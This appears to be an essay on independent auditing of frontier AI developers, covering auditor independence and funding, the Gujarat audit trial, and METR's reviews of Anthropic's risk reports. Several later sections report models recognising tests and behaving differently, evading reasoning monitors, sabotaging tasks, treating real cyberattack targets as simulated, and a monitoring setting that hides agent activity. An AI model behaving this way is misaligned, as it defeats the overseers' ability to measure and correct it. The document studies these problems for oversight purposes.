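Audit firms can't threaten to take their business away from the PCAOB, because most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. But the SEC must approve the board's budget, and it cut the 2026 total by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). A similar body for AI auditors would still be exposed to political pressure, though not to commercial pressure.

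### The Gujarat experiment

Companies still pay their own auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley, so the law's record can't show what would happen if they stopped. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence on this.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently making up numbers.

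Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a trial covering 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report found.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditor's readings at the same places, without warning the auditor.
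4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Auditors had learned to report numbers low enough to pass but high enough to be believable. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19 percent did when the engineers measured again.

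The new system made false passes 80 percent less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. One measure of organic waste in water fell from about 300 to 150 milligrams per liter. The extra auditing and re-checking cost at most about $580 per plant per year, according to the fuller account in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

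The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't establish which mattered most. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that each change depends on the others, because a plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the audits, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients if plants chose their own auditors.

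A second trial, run alongside the first, roughly doubled government inspections at some plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator imposed hardly any additional costly penalties, and the preliminary results showed no statistically significant drop in pollution. So better information about AI developers may not change much in states where the penalty equals a few minutes of a developer's revenue.

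Checking an AI auditor would also be harder. A smokestack reading has a right answer, and an engineer can repeat it a week later. Inspectors could re-check much of a compliance audit the same way, for example by pulling 30 release records and seeing whether each test result came before the release. But they couldn't score an auditor's judgment that a safeguard was adequate, because they would have no correct answer to compare it with.

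### Auditing large platforms in Europe

In the closest example from the technology industry, the company still pays the auditor. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold related services to the company in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms.

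The auditors judged platforms on each duty separately and found some breaches, so paying for an audit didn't guarantee a fully positive report. A platform that gets anything less has a month to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't follow them.

Auditors had the most difficulty with the vaguest duties. An auditor can easily test whether a platform offers a way to report illegal content. But the act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad dangers such as harm to elections or children, and no accepted standard defines what is enough. An auditor can confirm that the platform has a process for assessing these dangers without knowing whether its assessment is right. The act also didn't create a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, so the public can't tell how many of the favorable findings an inspector would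 uphold.

### Who could audit an AI developer

John Curran, the Republican leader of the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in an early draft of the state's AI bill would stop his neighbor from doing the audits, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added requirements that the auditor follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, as Levi and colleagues explain. But James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, point out in The Korea Times that Illinois has no license for these auditors and no board to discipline them.

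They say each kind of auditor lacks something the job requires. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a list of controls and can hire AI researchers, but they haven't yet worked out how to combine the two kinds of expertise. Groups that specialize in testing models have the technical knowledge but little experience with formal compliance audits, and many do research with the companies they would have to judge.

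The testing groups are also small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for models, has about 30. Good tests can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that properly testing a model's hacking ability would require buying information about unpublished security flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Auditors would also hold secrets worth stealing. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

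Evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers:

| Evaluator | Where the money comes from | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million in outside commitments over six months in 2026. It took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack. | Access to models, staff and internal evidence |
| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Anthropic pays directly for its staff to work inside the company | Payment and access |
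| AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits and develops standards | Donors, including employees of leading AI companies | Cooperation with its proposals |

The details about AVERI's donors come from The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Anthropic said in a blog post that it paid Faculty because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from a pool or from governments. Rice and Weber's finding about fees for other services is a reason to ask what else a large consultancy sells to the developer it evaluates.

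METR's example shows that refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. For its first report on risks inside AI companies, METR (2026) tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no control over its conclusions, but they decided which non-public evidence it could publish, so METR might not be able to show readers the basis for its conclusions. Concern about future access can also make evaluators cautious. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

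Auditors also depend on the developer's employees, and often learn the most from a candid engineer. In October OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote on X that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

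More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to let evaluators keep full editorial control, to admit several groups at once, and to give them the same access as the company's own safety staff. Admitting several groups would make it harder for a company to hide a problem by excluding one critic. But these arrangements would still be voluntary, and developers could withdraw them.

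### What the independence rules leave out

Illinois and California restrict an auditor's financial ties to the developer, and California also restricts business and employment ties that would impair objectivity. Auditors seeking California's special designation must report each year any funding that bears on their independence, according to Mondaq. For licensed accountants, California relies partly on its existing accountancy board, a disciplinary body with no equivalent for AI specialists.

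The FRONTIER Act's July text would add government licenses for verifiers. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers that depend on the labs for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Verifiers would then have a license to lose, but the largest developers would still hire their own verifiers.

These rules mostly deal with an auditor's other ties to the client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell, while others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. But an auditor with no shares and no job offer still wants next year's fee, and neither state bans companies from paying it.

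### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Assignment and pooled payment** have the best evidence. In the earlier example, the auditor lost $2 million by being honest because the developer could drop it. It wouldn't face that loss if a regulator assigned auditors. Pooled payment alone wouldn't fix this, because a developer that could still choose its auditor would choose a lenient one, whoever paid. An annual levy of $20 million on each of the five largest developers would raise $100 million a year, more than METR raised in its record six months.

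Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy partly answers this objection, because auditors there could still earn more by doing better work. A similar bonus would suit compliance audits, where inspectors can score accuracy, better than judgments about adequacy.

A bigger problem is the shortage of auditors. Gujarat's regulator had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year. If only three groups could competently audit a frontier developer and two had research ties to it, random assignment would leave one candidate. Until there are more qualified auditors, ARI's plan to let the developer choose one verifier and the government assign another seems more practical.

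**Mandatory auditor rotation** has little support. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with the same plant, but false reports continued because the plant could choose an equally lenient replacement. Three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make listed companies change audit firms regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required only the lead and reviewing partners to change. Forcing an AI auditor to leave every few years would also waste what it had learned about the developer's systems. Neither Illinois nor California appears to require rotation.

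Inspection of auditors worked in Gujarat as part of a package of reforms, and the PCAOB's rates improved under both the old and new boards. The PCAOB's troubles are a reason to write an inspector's funding and appointments into law, so that one administration can't easily weaken it. Inspectors would also need the original logs and test results to check an auditor's summary.

**Liability** is appealing in theory but has the least direct evidence behind it. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the fine in the example would have to be $20 million to match the $2 million an auditor loses by being honest. If inspectors raised the chance to 50 percent, a $4 million fine would be enough. A large accounting firm could pay that, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might stop auditing, leaving the work to firms that know less about AI.

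Someone who would lose money from a bad audit could also pay for it, as with the investor-paid ratings that Strobl and Xia studied. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, expects insurers to require independent evaluations before they cover AI companies or businesses that depend on them. An insurer would want to know about a faulty safeguard before it had to pay for the damage. But it would care only about losses up to its policy limit, and Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

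## Can frontier AI development be audited at its present pace?

Even an auditor who doesn't depend on the client for next year's fee needs claims that can be checked. When a manufacturer reports that a customer owes it $10 million, its auditor can write to the customer and ask. Accounting rules specify when a sale counts as revenue, so two auditors who read the same contract should usually agree. A real sale also leaves matching records, such as shipping documents and bank deposits, and an invented sale is hard to reconcile with all of them. The accounts cover a fixed year, and the factory changes little during the audit.

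An auditor of a frontier AI developer has much less to work with than a financial auditor. Krywko reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. The developer's records don't have to balance the way financial accounts do. Its staff also keep changing the models, the tools the models can use and the systems that monitor them, often before an auditor could finish a report on the previous version.

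### Promises an auditor can test

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy contains some promises that anyone could check and others that nobody yet can:

| What Anthropic promises | What an auditor could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a Risk Report every three to six months | The publication dates | Very little |
| To share the final unredacted report with at least 200 employees | The distribution list | Whether any of them felt free to object |
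| To publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | The dates of the decision and the analysis | Whether the company should have decided sooner |
| To keep its filters for weapons requests at least as robust as its original ones | How both filters handle the same attacks | Whether a new kind of attack would work |
| To require a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model | Whether a written argument exists, and who approved it | Whether the argument is strong |

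A junior auditor could check the publication dates in an afternoon. The 30-day rule is harder to audit because the 30 days start only when the company decides that a model is riskier, so a company that kept putting off the decision would never miss the deadline. The "strong argument" can't support an ordinary audit opinion, because it gives auditors no exact criterion to apply.

Adding a number to a threshold helps less than one might expect. To meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, AI progress must be twice as fast as both the expected pace and the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies "effective scale", a combination of computing power and better methods, by 9, so a year at double the pace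 would multiply it by 81.

METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In Anthropic's example, that range would mean effective scale growing by a factor of 17 to 729 in a year. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had probably been crossed. Days later, Anthropic decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, didn't cross it, a decision that thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* strongly disputes. Cotra's and Anthropic's judgments don't strictly contradict each other, because METR's estimate concerned a more advanced internal model. But an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had done the calculation its policy requires and still be unable to tell whether the answer was right.

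### Records that don't have to balance

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, step-by-step records of what a model did, for cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the internet by mistake. It found three break-ins at other organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly and used AI agents for the search, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

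Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The episode is a good argument for outside review, since preparing evidence for an outsider exposed the omission. However, an auditor who received only the original 141,000 transcripts might have had no reason to suspect that there were more. If a company leaves a sale out of its accounts, the customer's payment has no matching invoice, but a missing transcript creates no such discrepancy in other records.

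A control can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report itself, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. An auditor who confirmed during those months that the filter existed and that the right people had approved it could easily have passed it. The auditor would have had to send test requests through the live system to find the gap.

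### When a model recognizes the test

Auditors who test a live system still have to work out what the result means, because testing an AI model can change what it does, whereas counting the boxes in a warehouse doesn't change how many there are.

Once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can't distinguish it from a better model. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have reached that point. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, also reports the company's warning that results can change with the order of the answer options, or with whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. Two auditors could therefore test the same model for the same danger and report different scores.

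Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. Suppose a model sabotages 2 percent of its real tasks and the same share of tests it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests and sabotages only 0.1 percent of those, an auditor would measure a sabotage rate of 0.29 percent, about one-seventh of the true rate. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

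The problem is getting worse in at least some new models. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes that finding and also OpenAI's finding that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

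Models may also behave differently depending on who is asking. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that gave models the same tasks but changed who presented them. Models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously and to reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but auditors have lost one way to detect them. Older models' written reasoning sometimes included statements that they had recognized the person, and newer models' reasoning no longer does.

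A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated when justifying cyberattacks on them, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). The usual safeguards were switched off, but the finding still suggests that more realistic tests might not solve the problem, because a model that often encounters realistic tests has some reason to doubt that real situations are real.

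Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Records of ordinary use would provide such a sample. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that such a sample can't reveal new problems before they happen. A company can learn from ordinary use how often a model breaks small rules, but the sample would show the first serious sabotage only after it had happened.

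### A yearly audit of something that changes every few months

Illinois will require one audit a year. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, had made Mythos 5 available to customers by June, and released Mythos 5.2 in November. An audit covering the year to the end of March would have included none of these releases.

Even a faster review can fall behind. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, described its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after 15 July. Its review of the automated research section came out 16 days later, and Mythos 5.2 was released four days after that.

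Release dates also miss the period when only the company's own staff can use a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. Amodei rightly offered this as an example of costly restraint, but an auditor who examined models only at public release would have arrived four months late. A model used internally can write code for its successor or get into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

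Anthropic's policy partly covers this gap. Its Risk Reports must include any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy, and any that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models already covered. Anthropic decides which models meet the second condition.

AI-run research changes the evidence available to auditors as well as the pace of development. When engineers do the work, an auditor can ask them why they skipped a step. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, in the criticism Amodei was replying to, pointed out that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. For those tasks, an auditor may have only a log and whatever explanation the model gives. Anthropic expects the problem to become serious, and its policy recommends that once research is largely automated, developers carefully consider whether AI systems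 have manipulated the evidence used to assess them. The August Risk Report already includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment.

### Evidence that is dangerous to share

Auditors often need the same access that a thief or competitor would want. Remote access to a model's internal workings means sending credentials over the internet, and an attacker who stole them could copy the weights or remove safety controls. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that deep access can be safer on the company's premises.

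Keeping the evidence on site protects it but doesn't let anyone else check the auditor's reasoning. A company may also fear what the auditor will find. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that if assessments stay voluntary, companies that agree to them take on legal risks that less open competitors avoid.

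### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR has come closest to auditing a frontier developer's claims about risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is a pilot assessment of the four developers whose internal models it had tested. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. The assessment covered one month, from 16 February to 16 March.

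METR gathered evidence of what agents could do from eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack its own infrastructure, and from public information about agents' real-world performance. It also considered what it had not seen. It then charted known incidents by how deceptively the agent had behaved and how far it had knowingly exceeded its instructions, as a later progress report shows (METR, 2026). This is a sensible way to assess a new kind of risk, but it is closer to an intelligence assessment than to an audit, because no rule specifies how much reassurance an evaluator should take from the absence of an incident.

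That same month, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. After learning what Anthropic planned to change, METR published an updated review alongside the original and an account of the differences. The outside review had at least led Anthropic to revise its reasoning.

The most informative trial so far came in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the people using them. One danger is that a model used widely inside the company could secretly sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with evidence about their safety. In August, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low"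 to "low".

METR based its review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which included material withheld from the public, and didn't examine the company's systems for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but didn't change any conclusion.

Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from a misaligned model. METR's best guess was that the overall risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It put much less weight on their training or on the safeguards around them. METR concluded that the Risk Report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",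 and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. If an argument has three independent layers, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong, all three will fail only one time in a thousand. If we can rely only on the layer about capabilities, the chance of failure is one in ten. That layer also gets weaker as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about the July models doesn't automatically apply to the models Anthropic released in the autumn.

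The withheld material contained examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers about this without publishing the examples, which is useful even though readers have to take its word for it. But the evidence came from a document Anthropic had written, so if the company had overlooked a monitoring failure, METR would probably have overlooked it too.

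METR had far better access for its other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, it analyzed internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public Risk Report understated the speedup in progress.

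METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry about safety as well as profit. METR learned much more in November than in October, but because of the redactions, the public could verify much less of it. METR did keep the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information; otherwise, readers might not have known how much was missing.

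### Putting evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access similar to that of a company's own safety staff and usually work in its offices. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing one software setting could cause Anthropic to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

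A second attempt, after the attack on Hugging Face, was less satisfactory. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the affected infrastructure. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously and initially to cover the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models themselves. A company that refused a request for information would have to explain why. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter,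 and unresolved problems would go to the board.

Evaluators working inside an AI company would have much better access. They could see the live system instead of a copy prepared for a visit, ask engineers follow-up questions, and notice when a document didn't match what staff actually did. They could also start investigating an incident on the day it happened.

Having evaluators work alongside a company's staff wouldn't set a standard for acceptable risk, and it would put pressure on the evaluators' independence even if the company never paid them. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who go to Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's right to redact proprietary information,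 although Amodei has promised not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. A waiting period before evaluators could join a competitor, like the one-year limit on some American bank examiners, would protect secrets but wouldn't keep evaluators from becoming close to the staff.

### Conclusions that expire, and checks that never stop

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an auditor's conclusions lapse whenever the system changes. Customers then couldn't mistake an opinion on the July version of a model for one on the November version.

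But expiry works only if someone notices the change. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its classifier, and an opinion that depended on that classifier would have looked valid the whole time. Expiry also doesn't speed up the next audit. If a company makes an important change every month and an audit takes three months, every opinion will have lapsed by the time it is issued. Companies would then push for conditions so loose that few changes would trigger expiry.

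Continuous monitoring could solve part of this. Software could check every release for the required signatures and alert an outside auditor within minutes if one was missing. In the earlier example, the auditor would have learned of the unsigned May release that Friday, without relying on a sample that happened to include it. The same system could report any change that meant an audit opinion no longer applied.

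Monitoring what agents do is much harder than monitoring signatures. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 75 years of full-time work, so Anthropic used Claude. Auditors would have to use AI too, and somebody would have to test whether the AI reviewer missed things or was more lenient toward models like itself. The flaw METR found in March is also a warning that a wrong setting can hide part of the activity from a monitor that works perfectly on the rest.

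### Auditing procedures first

Auditors can already check procedures, so they could start with those and give formal opinions on risk later. Anthropic's yearly outside review has roughly this scope. The auditors that developers have agreed to hire by the end of December could first check release approvals, publication dates, whether incident records are complete, and the tests of live filters. Even a yearly audit would suit these checks reasonably well, because procedures change less often than models.

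A clean opinion on procedures still wouldn't be an adequacy assessment. Auditors could make that clear by publishing a separate risk assessment in the form METR used in October, with a best guess, the main reason for it, and a description of the missing evidence. They shouldn't call this assessment an audit opinion, but it could still influence a board's decision about a release.

Regulators could find out when risk claims are ready for a proper audit by giving two qualified teams the same evidence and comparing their answers. The teams should nearly always agree on whether a release followed the approval rule. However, METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same internal data and disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research.
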